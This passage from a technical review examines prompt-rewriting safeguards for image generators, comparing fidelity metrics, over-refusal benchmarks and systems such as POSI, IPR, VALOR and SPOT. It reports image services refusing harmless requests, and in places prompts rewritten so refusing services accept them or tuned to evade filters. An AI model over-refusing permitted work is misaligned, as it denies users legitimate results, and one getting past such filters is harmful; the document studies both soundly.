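The loss of fidelity can therefore fall almost entirely on risky prompts. In the previous section's imaginary service, 5,000 of a million prompts were unsafe. If the provider lowers the risk of each from 0.6 to 0.1, the minimum movement averaged over all million prompts is 0.0025. The bound does not require any change to the other 995,000.

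Lee and colleagues say that safety always requires moving away from the original model. Meng and colleagues call the image quality lost to a defense the "safety tax", and they report avoiding it with an extra module. A provider can attach this module only with access to the model's internals. They measured the tax on harmless prompts, where the bound allows it to be zero, which helps to reconcile the two claims.

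Lee and colleagues also compared safety methods and found that those with the lowest inappropriate-content scores on harmful prompts tended to drift furthest from the original model on harmless captions. They present this as support for their theory, but harmless captions carry almost no risk to remove, so the bound doesn't predict any drift there. More likely, many safety methods are imprecise. The paper's own method combined low risk with very little drift, which suggests that the pattern is avoidable.

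The bound is a minimum, and a rewriter will usually be well above it. To meet it exactly, a safeguard would have to keep the 40% of images that were safe and replace five-sixths of the unsafe ones with other safe images from the same prompt. Redrawing an image when it fails a check comes close to this. A rewriter changes the whole distribution, including the safe images. If every new image shows a blue dress and only 2% of the old ones did, the distance is at least 0.98, although the minimum is 0.5.

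Total variation also doesn't measure how different the pictures are. Putting the woman in a dress and replacing her with a lighthouse both give a distance close to 1. The distance doesn't measure whether the user minds the change, either. A student who wanted a figure study has no use for the dressed version, but someone who wanted a quiet reading scene may be happy with it.

For risky prompts, Lee and colleagues compare the new images with those the unmodified model would make from the nearest safe prompt, rather than from the original prompt. This is a mathematical version of closeness to the permitted part of the prompt. A rewriter that always found the nearest safe prompt would have zero deviation by this standard, but the standard depends on how one measures "nearest".

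### How researchers measure fidelity

Nobody can calculate the total variation distance for a real image model, because it would require the probability of every possible set of images. Researchers use substitutes, most often the CLIP score. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to pair images with their captions. It turns a text $p$ and an image $x$ into vectors $f(p)$ and $g(x)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

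$$\mathrm{CLIP}(p, x) = \frac{f(p) \cdot g(x)}{\lVert f(p) \rVert\, \lVert g(x) \rVert}$$

Many papers multiply the score by 100. Because the score reduces the whole comparison to one number, a picture with the right subject but the wrong count, or with two colors swapped, may score nearly as well as a correct one.

The CLIP score also depends on which prompt the picture is compared with. If it is the original prompt, losing the nudity can lower the score just as losing a harmless detail such as a window can. If it is the rewritten prompt, the score doesn't reflect anything the rewriter dropped. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports CLIP scores for sexual prompts before and after rewriting. With one of its language models, the score rose from 26.70 to 27.69 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 24.47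 to 27.10 on another image model, and fell slightly on two more. The rises are easy to explain if the pictures were compared with the rewritten prompts, since a plain description is easier to draw. In that case, they are little evidence that the user's request survived.

Jeon and colleagues did compare their pictures with the original prompts, using a similar score from a different model, BLIP. Their rewriter checks the generated picture and may revise the prompt again. When the maximum number of revisions rose from one to three, the inappropriate-content score fell from 0.18 to 0.13 and the BLIP score from 0.2329 to 0.2122, so the gain in safety came with some loss of fidelity. With a larger version of the rewriter, the inappropriate-content score fell from 0.19 to 0.16, while the BLIP score fell only from 0.2446 to 0.2385. The larger version with three revisions was both safer and more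 faithful than the small version with one, so the trade-off depends partly on the rewriter's skill. The BLIP score can't show how much of the lost fidelity came from removing prohibited content and how much from unnecessary changes.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and the formula compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features of the real images ($r$) with those of the generated ones ($g$):

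$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

A lower FID is better. The real images usually come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people, and the model generates its set from the same captions. FID is sensitive to blur, artifacts and a loss of variety. But it doesn't measure whether an image matches its caption, because the formula doesn't include the captions. Shuffling the generated images among the captions would leave the FID unchanged. The value also depends on which images go into the calculation and how many, so figures are comparable only within one paper. Zhao and colleagues report 17.04 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards, while Lee and colleagues report 32.34 for its close relative, version 1.5.

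A cheaper method compares the two prompts and ignores the images. A language model turns each prompt into a vector, called a sentence embedding, and the distance is the angle between the vectors. For an original prompt $c$, a rewrite $c'$ and an embedding $\phi$,

$$d(c, c') = \arccos\left(\frac{\phi(c) \cdot \phi(c')}{\lVert \phi(c) \rVert\, \lVert \phi(c') \rVert}\right)$$

Lee and colleagues define the nearest safe prompt this way. A rewriter can then compare many candidates without generating any images, but like a prompt filter, the method ignores the pictures. Prompts for hateful graffiti and for a mural against hatred may have a small angle between their embeddings because they share a wall, a neighborhood and a theme. Lee and colleagues tried two other embedding models and found that the results hardly changed, but they tested only safety and harmless captions, not whether rewrites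 of harmful prompts kept their meaning.

Yes-or-no questions come closest to separating the prohibited part of a prompt from the rest. An evaluator breaks the prompt into requirements and asks a vision-language model whether the image meets each one, such as whether it is an oil painting, whether the woman is reading and whether it is dusk. If the evaluator leaves out the question about nudity, the score covers only the permitted part of the prompt. Tests on copyrighted characters use a consistency score for much the same purpose.

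However, the questions cover only what their writer thought to ask, and they rarely penalize additions like the blue dress. The vision-language model can also answer incorrectly, and the results depend on which text the questions come from. Meng and colleagues had a model check each image against the safe prompt, which can't reveal what was lost in rewriting. Only their human reviewers compared the images with the original prompts.

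Most papers on safe image generation report CLIP scores and FID on COCO captions, which are nearly all harmless. These results measure how well a safeguard preserves the model's behavior on harmless prompts. They don't measure fidelity on the prompts the safeguard was built to rewrite, because the test includes none of them.

Even for harmless prompts, average scores can understate the effect of rewriting because they include prompts the rewriter left unchanged. Lee and colleagues counted how many of 3,000 COCO captions each rewriter left unchanged. The share was 25.9% for POSI, a text-only rewriter from 2024, 54.9% for Jeon and colleagues' method, 92.4% for Zhao and colleagues' and 97.7% for their own. An unchanged caption gives exactly the original distribution of images, so this share directly measures a rewriter's restraint. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Jeon and colleagues' method had an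 average CLIP score of 30.10, against 33.42 with no safeguard. If the unchanged captions still averaged 33.42, the rewritten ones averaged only about 26, a drop more than twice as large as the overall one.

Filters can look better than they are for a different reason. In the same comparison, the text filter GuardT2I refused 32.87% of the captions, and its CLIP score of 33.20 covered only the captions it let through.

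### Why safety cannot be scored alone

An image generator that answered every prompt with the same photograph of a lighthouse would score zero on both attack success rate and inappropriate content, the best possible result on each. It would also get a perfect score on a test of refusals, because it never refuses a prompt. Only a measure of fidelity would show that it is useless. Jeon and colleagues' reward includes a term for matching the prompt, without which this generator would receive the maximum reward.

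Zhao and colleagues tested a milder version while measuring what each part of their system contributed. They removed the detectors and rewrote every prompt in a set of 412 about behavior in places such as memorials and mosques. About three-fifths of the prompts were unsafe. This variant missed none of them, but it also rewrote every harmless prompt. The full system missed 11.2% of the unsafe prompts and intervened on 6.5% of the harmless ones, so the variant would rank higher on miss rate alone.

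### What over-refusal tests add

A refusal is the extreme case of lost fidelity, since the user gets nothing. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how often image generators refuse harmless requests. A language model wrote 4,600 prompts in nine categories that sound risky but are meant to be harmless, such as requests for violent scenes in video games. People checked samples and found over 92% of the prompts in every category harmless. The language model then turned a subset of the prompts into 1,785 harmful counterparts.

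The tests covered five services built on models from 2023 and 2024. For harmful prompts, a safe outcome is either a refusal or an image that at least two of three vision-language models classified as harmless. All figures are percentages.

| System | Harmless refused, all categories | Harmful ending safely, all categories | Harmless refused, sexual content | Harmful ending safely, sexual content | Harmless refused, copyright | Harmful ending safely, copyright |
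|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5 | 67.4 | 34.0 | 99.5 | 5.5 | 40.0 |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7 | 82.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 | 47.0 | 73.0 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts (rank correlation 0.898), and Cheng and colleagues describe this trade-off as fundamental. But their table suggests that much of it was avoidable. DALL·E 3 through the API was safer on average than both Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and refused fewer harmless prompts than either. On sexual content, Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless prompts as DALL·E 3's API but was only half a percentage point safer. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused a larger share of harmless prompts (72.5%) than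 of harmful ones (58.4%).

The refusal rates overstate how often ordinary users were refused, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. The copyright labels are also less reliable than the other labels, since up to 24.5% of the supposedly harmless copyright prompts led to images that the judges called harmful.

Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the harmless prompts so that the services would accept them. The refusal rate for sexual-content prompts fell from 36.5% to 7.0% for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, but only from 68.0% to 50.5% for Imagen 3. Human raters judged that 66.2% of the sexual-content rewrites and 44.0% of the illegal-activity rewrites kept the original meaning. Rewrites that added context usually preserved the meaning, while those that replaced a sensitive word with a vague one often did not.

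These rewrites were meant to avoid refusals, not to make harmful prompts safe, so the figures don't apply directly to safety rewriters. They are still a warning, because the prompts had no prohibited part and the user was entitled to everything the rewrites lost. The language model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), released with the image generator that March, gives figures for the downside of refusals in OpenAI's own product. It compares two setups. In one, the service relied on classifiers to block prompts and finished images. In the other, the chat model could also refuse to start generating. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules.

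| Test prompts | Safety, blocking only | Safety, with chat refusals | Not over-refusing, blocking only | Not over-refusing, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Human red teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Realistic prompts | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

In the automated tests, the refusals raised safety by 0.6 percentage points and over-refusal by 6.9 points. On prompts meant to resemble real use, both rose by 0.3 points. The layer mostly over-refuses requests near the boundary of what is allowed, which are rare in practice but matter a great deal to the people who make them, such as artists and health educators. Over-refusal rose less than average for erotic content, where the score for not over-refusing fell from 0.875 to 0.859 in the automated tests.

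In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behavior explained the launch as a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. A year and a half later, the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reported results that differed sharply by subject when OpenAI gave the main model prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For hateful content, 87.7% of the prompts ended in a safe picture and 11.9% in a block. For sexual content, 10.4% ended in a safe picture and 89.1% in a block. The test counts any safe picture as a success, whether or not it kept the rest of what the prompt asked for.

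## Rewriters that see only the text

A prompt rewriter replaces the user's prompt $c$ with another prompt, $r(c)$, and leaves the image model unchanged. The risk therefore changes from $u(c)$ to $u(r(c))$. For a harmless prompt, $r(c)$ should be $c$. The simplest rewriters work from the prompt alone. Some are general language models that follow a written policy, and others are smaller models trained for the task.

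### What counts as rewriting

Unlike refusing a prompt, rewriting it still gives the user a picture. Two other techniques also do this, but they steer the image model without changing the user's words.

One is the negative prompt, which requires grey-box access. A provider usually applies the same negative prompt to every request, including harmless ones.

The other is the soft prompt, a short series of vectors that a provider places in front of the vectors for the user's words. Training sets these vectors, which needn't correspond to any words, so nobody can read a soft prompt or type it into a commercial service. One such method, PromptGuard, trains its soft prompts on pairs of pictures, each a harmful image and a version edited to be safe. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, used pairs of texts instead. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts and kept 572 pairs in which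 the rewrite stayed close to the original and produced a safe image. They then trained soft prompts that make the generator treat a harmful prompt much like its safe rewrite. A small classifier estimates how harmful each prompt is and weakens the soft prompt for harmless ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, PromptSafe reduced the share of unsafe images from 38.2% to 2.4%, compared with 6.2% for PromptGuard.

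PromptSafe uses rewritten prompts only as training data. Once trained, it inserts vectors after the text encoder, so it isn't a black-box method. Despite its title, *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that outputs altered vectors rather than a prompt. The method finds the word vectors most responsible for a text classifier flagging the prompt and adjusts them until the classifier no longer flags it. A true rewriter produces ordinary text that a person can read and any text-to-image model will accept.

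### A language model with a written policy

The best-documented example is DALL·E 3, from 2023. When users asked ChatGPT for an image, ChatGPT wrote the prompt that went to the image model. OpenAI used this step to remove public figures' names and make branded objects generic, and also to add details to vague requests and specify what people looked like when the user had not. In one published example, ChatGPT changed a famous player's name to "a professional basketball player" and left the rest of the scene, a horse race in Kentucky, unchanged.

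OpenAI had added the instruction about people's appearance because the early model mostly drew people who looked white, young and female. The instruction was meant to reduce bias rather than block forbidden content, but it had side effects that any rewriter might have. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewrites could change a prompt's meaning, introduce new biases and go against what the user wanted. Early versions added too much detail, sometimes putting people into scenes that had none or giving human traits to things that weren't human. One rewritten prompt for a fantasy scene about tiny potato kings placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

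Small edits could also have large effects. Adding only the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man. A rewriter that replaces a single word may therefore alter parts of the picture that the word doesn't describe, and it can't detect these changes because it sees only the text.

The language model also didn't follow its instructions perfectly. OpenAI scored how well the rewritten prompts matched its guidelines on describing people, using a scale meaningful only for comparing setups. Better instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Passing the result through a second rewriter raised it to 75.3 with GPT-4 and 77.1 with a fine-tuned version of the smaller GPT-3.5. OpenAI launched with the better instructions alone because a second rewriter would have made the system slower and more complex.

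In its more recent system cards, OpenAI emphasizes refusing requests and blocking pictures, though the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 may still involve some rewriting.

### Training a rewriter on the pictures it causes

A language model that follows a policy edits the text without information about which edits make the pictures safer. Wu, Gao and colleagues tried to train a rewriter to learn this from experience in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (NAACL 2024). Their system, POSI, uses a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA language model, which they trained in three steps.

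First, they needed pairs of "toxic" and "clean" prompts. They wrote a few by hand and gave them as examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then rewrote 3,561 prompts from the I2P collection. They instructed it to change only the words that would have a negative effect.

Second, they fine-tuned LLaMA on these pairs to produce the clean prompt when given the toxic one. This step is ordinary supervised learning and uses no images.

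Third, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For each of 842 further prompts, LLaMA wrote a rewrite, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made ten images from it, and two other models scored the images. If $\pi(c' \mid c)$ is the probability that the rewriter turns prompt $c$ into $c'$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability before this step began, the reward is

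$$R(c, c') = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G(\cdot \mid c')}\bigl[5\,(1 - q(x)) + \min(0.31,\; s(c, x))\bigr] - \beta\,\frac{\pi(c' \mid c)}{\pi_0(c' \mid c)}$$

Here $q(x)$ is the Q16 image classifier's confidence that picture $x$ is inappropriate, and $s(c, x)$ is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the original prompt. The last term, a penalty with $\beta = 0.02$, discourages the rewriter from producing meaningless text that happens to score well.

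The reward gives up to 5 points for safety and at most 0.31 for agreement with the original prompt, so lowering Q16's confidence by 0.062 adds as much as the entire fidelity term. A rewriter that replaced every prompt with a request for a lighthouse would get about 94% of the maximum before the penalty. Wu and colleagues capped the fidelity term near unmodified Stable Diffusion's average on these prompts, about 0.3, because they found that rewarding higher values made training unstable and the images less safe.

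Training therefore uses thousands of generated images, but the finished rewriter only reads a prompt and writes a new one, so a service that uses it doesn't need to generate extra images. Training needs only the images, not the image model's weights, so in principle the whole procedure works with black-box access.

For the main test, Wu and colleagues set aside 300 I2P prompts, 50 in each of six categories such as sexual content and violence. They added 30 prompts built from templates, which were more likely to produce inappropriate images, and generated ten images per prompt. An image counted as inappropriate if Q16 or a nudity detector flagged it. The table shows the percentage of inappropriate images for three Stable Diffusion models from 2022.

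| Image model | I2P, original | I2P, fine-tuning only | I2P, full POSI | Templates, original | Templates, full POSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49 | 38 | 24 | 72 | 26 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 45 | 37 | 25 | 86 | 33 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43 | 35 | 23 | 81 | 28 |

Reinforcement learning, which trains on the images that the edits produce, accounts for more than half of the improvement on the I2P prompts. The difference is greater still for sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where fine-tuning on a language model's edits alone lowered the rate from 63% to 50%, and the full method lowered it to 26%.

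Because Q16 supplied the reward and helped grade the test, POSI might only have learned to produce images that Q16 rates as safe. Wu and colleagues checked this with a different classifier, and the rate again fell by about half, from 25% to 13% on the I2P prompts. The rewriter also worked on versions 2.0 and 2.1, although its training images all came from version 1.4. However, these models are closely related.

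The researchers also compared POSI with a negative prompt of twenty terms. The negative prompt did nearly as well on the I2P prompts (27% inappropriate images) but worse on the templates (44%). Using both methods lowered the rates to 13% and 15%, so a provider with access to the sampling process has reason to combine them.

### What POSI removed

Wu and colleagues measured fidelity as BLIP similarity between the pictures and the original prompts. When they added POSI to methods that steer sampling, similarity fell by an average of 12%, which they considered marginal. Their published examples look worse than that. POSI rewrote a prompt about a shop's cat watching an armed robbery as one about a person "engaging in a friendly interaction" with the cat. A woman crying beside her dead husband, a knight, became a woman embracing her knight companion. A request for a photorealistic painting of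 a disturbing, creepy person became "Soaring into enlightenment, charcoal drawing, sketch", which changed both the subject and the medium.

The training data helps to explain why POSI removed a grieving widow, which few policies would forbid. Despite the instruction to change only harmful words, the examples given to GPT-3.5 Turbo changed a "night of despair" to an "evening of happiness" and a bad apple to a normal one. The rewriter learned from these examples to treat sadness and decay as unsafe, and the reward then gave it little incentive to keep them.

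POSI also had no set of harmless prompts to train it to leave such prompts unchanged. All its training prompts came from I2P, and the researchers treated them as toxic, although people later judged more than a third of I2P to be safe or irrelevant. This probably explains why POSI left only about a quarter of harmless captions unchanged in Lee and colleagues' comparison. Jeon and colleagues later used "keep" as the training answer for prompts that needed no change.

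Wu and colleagues rewrote 20 prompts that both DALL·E 3 and Midjourney had refused. DALL·E 3 then accepted 18 of the rewrites, and Midjourney accepted 19. Acceptance is weak evidence of a good rewrite, though. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote prompts about illegal activity, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 3% of the rewrites, compared with 74% of the originals, but most of the rewrites had lost the original meaning.

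### Text-only rewriting since 2025

Language models have improved so much since POSI that researchers now often skip the special training. They rely on instructions again, as OpenAI did, but make them more specific or apply them more selectively.

Zhao and colleagues' system first identifies what is wrong with a prompt, then chooses rewriting instructions for that problem. It has separate instructions for explicit content, conflicts with social values and harmful intentions. A rewrite replaces the original only if it passes another safety check. Matching the instructions to the problem should limit unnecessary edits, since instructions for removing nudity don't call for changes to a prompt's political content.

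*Boogu-Image-0.1*, a July 2026 report on an open image generator, describes a reasoning model that rewrites prompts to clarify vague requests, which improves the picture, and to remove unsafe content. The report also states that the rewriter should leave a prompt essentially unchanged if it is already clear and free of conflicts, a standard that POSI did not meet. Rewriters with more world knowledge and better reasoning improved the pictures more, which suggests that prompt rewriting will benefit from further progress in language models.

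In *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (August 2026), Sakurai, Yan and Xu replaced POSI's trained model with GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from 2024, and gave it instructions but no training for the task. On harmless captions, the CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell only from 25.93 to 25.32. In separate tests, the rewriter cut the share of images showing a recognizable forbidden character from 84% to 9%, though other characters also became harder to recognize.

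How much rewriting reduced nudity depended heavily on the image model. Sakurai and colleagues used four sets of adversarial prompts, which earlier researchers had tuned to produce nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, rewriting lowered the share of images with detected nudity by between 11% and 59%, depending on the set. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model from 2024, it lowered the share by between 44% and 72%. After rewriting, the set that resisted most on the older model still produced nudity in 64.6% of that model's images, compared with 23.1% of the newer model's. On ordinary I2P prompts, where nudity was much rarer, the rate on the older model fell only from 9.7% to 8.4%.

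Sakurai and colleagues' own method inspects the unfinished picture during denoising and intervenes when nudity begins to appear. At its strongest setting, it reduced the rate on the most resistant set to 5.4%. It needs access to the model's internals to calculate how changes to the text vectors would alter the picture. GPT-4o-mini also isn't a strong language model by 2026 standards, and a better one would probably close some of the gap.

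### Guessing what the model will draw

A text-only rewriter has no access to the generated image, so even a much better language model would have to estimate $u(r(c))$ from the words. POSI learned from images during training, but it learned only how Stable Diffusion 1.4 tends to respond to certain kinds of wording. It can't detect when a particular image is an exception, or when the provider has switched to a model that responds differently. On the I2P test, about a quarter of the images were still inappropriate after rewriting, and POSI could not detect them.

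OpenAI had this problem with public figures. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew the famous person even after ChatGPT had removed the name, presumably because the rest of the description still pointed to that person. The rewritten prompt followed the policy, so the failure was visible only in the image. OpenAI responded in part by checking the finished images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* that rewriting protects much less when the unsafe meaning is in a part of the request that the rewriter has to preserve.

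A rewriter that can't see the generated images can also be less faithful to the original prompt. For the painting of the woman by the window, adding a dress would probably be enough, but a text-only rewriter can't check the resulting image. If it has to keep the risk low, its safest course is to change more than necessary, perhaps by removing the dusk and the somber mood as well. Better judgment about language reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

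In Lee and colleagues' design, a language model scores possible rewrites for safety and for closeness to the original prompt. Because the safety score is an inexact measure of the risk, they use it to choose which rewrite to try first, and a second model then examines the picture.

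## Rewriters that check the generated image

Checking the generated image lets a rewriter leave more of the request unchanged, because the new prompt no longer has to produce a safe image almost every time. If a prompt gives an unsafe image one time in five, the service can discard that image and generate another.

A rewriter can also use the generated image to fix the prompt. If a prompt for "red liquid" produces an image of blood, a vision-language model can recognize the blood and reword the prompt, even though the original wording seemed harmless. A suspicious prompt that produces an acceptable image doesn't need rewriting.

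Research outside safety also supports checking the generated image. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a paper on making images match their prompts more closely, found that a language model gained little from criticizing and revising its own rewrites. Showing it an intermediate image helped substantially, because it could not detect spatial and physical errors from the text alone.

### Two earlier systems, IPR and VALOR

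In Iterative Prompt Refinement (IPR), a method by Jeon and colleagues, the image model first generates an image from the original prompt. A vision-language model then examines the image and the prompt. It outputs either "keep", in which case the user gets the image, or a new prompt for the image model. The cycle repeats up to a set limit, three rewrites in the main tests. The vision-language model receives the original prompt and the latest image but not the earlier attempts, so it can't take into account which changes have already failed.

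To train the rewriter, the researchers generated images from 3,390 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used GPT-4.1 to label each prompt "keep" or "rewrite". Reinforcement learning then rewarded rewrites that improved on the previous image. It also gave a bonus of 0.3 for choosing "keep", so the rewriter should stop when the expected gain from another attempt is below 0.3. Raising the bonus to 0.5 increased the inappropriate-content score after three rounds from 0.13 to 0.29.

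On I2P prompts, IPR scored 0.18 after one round and 0.13 after three, compared with 0.24 for the text-only POSI (lower is better). But the Q16 classifier supplied part of IPR's reward and also helped grade the test. When the researchers replaced Q16 with a different classifier, most of IPR's lead disappeared. IPR then scored 0.14 after one round and 0.11 after three, compared with 0.13 for POSI and 0.25 without a rewriter.

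Image feedback should help most on an unfamiliar image model, but the results there were mixed. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, IPR beat POSI on the I2P prompts, but on the template prompts POSI scored 0.28 and IPR 0.29 after three rounds.

One reason may be that IPR often returned unchecked pictures, because when the rounds run out it returns the last picture without checking it. The smaller version of the rewriter output "keep" within three rounds for only 15% of prompts, so most of its final pictures were unchecked. The larger version output "keep" within three rounds for 89%.

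*CopyJudge* (2025) uses a similar loop for images that resemble copyrighted works.

VALOR, the system by Zhao and colleagues that matches its rewriting instructions to the problem, also checks the generated image, but it retries only once. If the image fails a safety check, VALOR adds a phrase such as "in illustration style" to the prompt and generates a new image. It does not show the failed image to the language model that rewrote the prompt. A user who wanted a photograph may therefore get an illustration, which can still show nudity. On sexual I2P prompts, the full system raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's share of safe images from 67.9% to 92.7%.

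VALOR also looks for prompts that attach words of negation or prohibition to an unsafe subject, and rewrites them before generating an image. A notice that naked running is forbidden is harmless as text, and a language model reads it correctly, but image models represent prohibition badly and may draw the naked runner.

### How SPOT chooses a rewrite

Lee and colleagues designed SPOT around a threshold $\tau$, the highest acceptable risk, which they set at 0.05. Ideally, a rewriter would leave alone every prompt whose risk is below $\tau$ and replace every other prompt with the nearest one that is. No one can do this exactly, because measuring the risk of each candidate would require many images. SPOT approximates it in five steps:

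1. A language model proposes 16 rewrites of the prompt.
2. The same model estimates the risk of each candidate from its text. It has to choose between "A", safe, and "B", unsafe, and the estimate is the probability it gives to B as a share of the probability it gives to both.
3. SPOT ranks the candidates, including the original prompt, and picks the best. If the estimated risk is still above 0.05, it asks for rewrites of that candidate, for up to three rounds.
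4. The image model draws one picture from the chosen prompt.
5. A vision-language model trained for safety scores the picture in the same A-or-B format. If the score is at most 0.05, the user gets the picture. Otherwise SPOT returns to the original prompt and starts again with new rewrites, until it reaches a limit on attempts.

The ranking in step 3 uses the angle $d(c, c')$ between the sentence embeddings of the original prompt $c$ and the candidate $c'$. It adds a penalty if the estimated risk $\hat{u}(c')$ is above the threshold:

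$$J(c, c') = d(c, c') + \alpha \max\bigl(0,\; \hat{u}(c') - \tau\bigr)$$

The lowest score wins, and the default $\alpha$ is 20. For the painting of the nude woman at the window, the ranking might look like this, with invented distances and risks:

| Candidate | Distance | Estimated risk | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0 | 0.80 | 15.00 |
| The woman is loosely wrapped in a sheet | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.55 |
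| The woman wears a blue dress | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| A lighthouse at dusk | 1.20 | 0.01 | 1.20 |

The dress ranks first even though the lighthouse is safer, because SPOT gives no credit for lowering the risk below the threshold. POSI's training reward, by contrast, always favored more safety. Above the threshold, safety outweighs almost everything else in SPOT, so the sheet ranks below the lighthouse despite being much closer to the request. A candidate with an estimated risk above about 0.21 ranks below any candidate that meets the threshold, because the angle can never exceed $\pi$.

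Ranking by text first saves a lot of computing. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the whole process averaged 0.38 seconds per prompt, versus 1.93 seconds when the vision-language model scored images throughout the search. In one test, Lee and colleagues generated an image from each of 1,000 unsafe prompts without rewriting them. Only 4.4% of the images passed the check, but among the ten prompts with the lowest estimated risk, nine passed.

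SPOT's drawback is that it uses the generated image only to accept or reject a result. If the language model estimates the original prompt's risk at 0.05 or less, that prompt gets a ranking score of zero, which no rewrite can beat. In the published algorithm, each new attempt then generates another image from the same prompt. This works well for a harmless prompt, such as one for a picnic, that occasionally produces a forbidden image, because the request doesn't change. But if the prompt contains a visual synonym that nearly always produces the forbidden image, SPOT would keep trying the same prompt until it ran out of attempts. IPR could reword such a prompt, because its rewriter gets feedback on what went wrong.

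### What SPOT's results show

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns give inappropriate-content scores on three sets of risky prompts: I2P, the 8,000 test prompts of CoProV2, and 932 prompts from an earlier study, *Unsafe Diffusion*. The last two columns give FID and CLIP scores on 3,000 harmless COCO captions.

| Method | I2P | CoProV2 | *Unsafe Diffusion* | COCO FID (lower is better) | COCO CLIP (higher is better) |
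|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 32.34 | 33.42 |
| VALOR | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 32.61 | 33.28 |
| POSI | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 34.26 | 28.49 |
| IPR | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 37.78 | 30.10 |
| SPOT | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 32.46 | 33.36 |

SPOT has the best result in every column except FID and CLIP score, where the undefended model does better. It also had the lowest inappropriate-content scores on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on SDXL, a 2023 model. Prompts altered by four automated evasion methods raised its CoProV2 score from 0.04 to at most 0.06.

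SPOT uses a safety-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL to decide which images to accept, while this test scored the results with Q16 and the nudity detector NudeNet. SPOT's low scores are therefore stronger evidence than if the same classifier had done both jobs. IPR was trained with Q16, so any bias in the scoring should have favored IPR over SPOT.

It is less clear how much of SPOT's improvement over POSI comes from checking the image, because SPOT also uses a newer language model, considers more candidates and follows stricter instructions. In another test, the researchers kept the image check the same and changed only the language model. With a half-billion-parameter model, the I2P score was 0.14, barely below POSI's 0.15. Larger models from the same family lowered it to 0.04. The quality of the rewrites therefore still matters a great deal, even with an image check.

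The image check is also far stricter than Q16 and NudeNet, the detectors that graded the test. It rejected 95.6% of the images generated from 1,000 unrewritten prompts, whereas the detectors flag only about half of the images that such prompts produce. Some of the additional rejections were probably right, because the detectors miss some unsafe images. But the instructions in the paper's appendix tell the model to accept only content fit for a children's picture book or for a "COCO-style" collection that is safe for toddlers. It must reject images that show fear, conflict, suffering or a dark atmosphere, and any image it is unsure about. These rules and the instruction to make every rewritten scene cheerful exclude many pictures that an ordinary provider would allow, such as a funeral or a battlefield.

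The COCO scores can't measure this loss because COCO captions describe everyday scenes, which the checker is instructed to accept. SPOT left nearly all the captions unchanged. A better test would use somber or alarming prompts that a provider's policy permits, and could start with Cheng and colleagues' collection of harmless prompts that sound risky.

A provider could keep the algorithm but write more permissive instructions or raise $\tau$. Either change would probably raise the inappropriate-content scores, as raising $\tau$ from 0.05 to 0.5 did for Lee and colleagues. The published scores therefore apply to a service suitable for toddlers, and a service for adults is unlikely to match them while keeping the content it allows.

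### DiSCO and repairs by added words

*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole prompt and adds a short suffix that steers the result away from nudity. The method uses images to choose the suffix.

The service first generates an image from the original prompt and gives it to the user unless NudeNet flags it. If the image is flagged, DiSCO begins a search that uses 25 safe and 25 unsafe reference images, which were generated by the same image model and labeled by people in advance. Three annotators agreed unanimously on 81% of the images that none of them had marked as uncertain.

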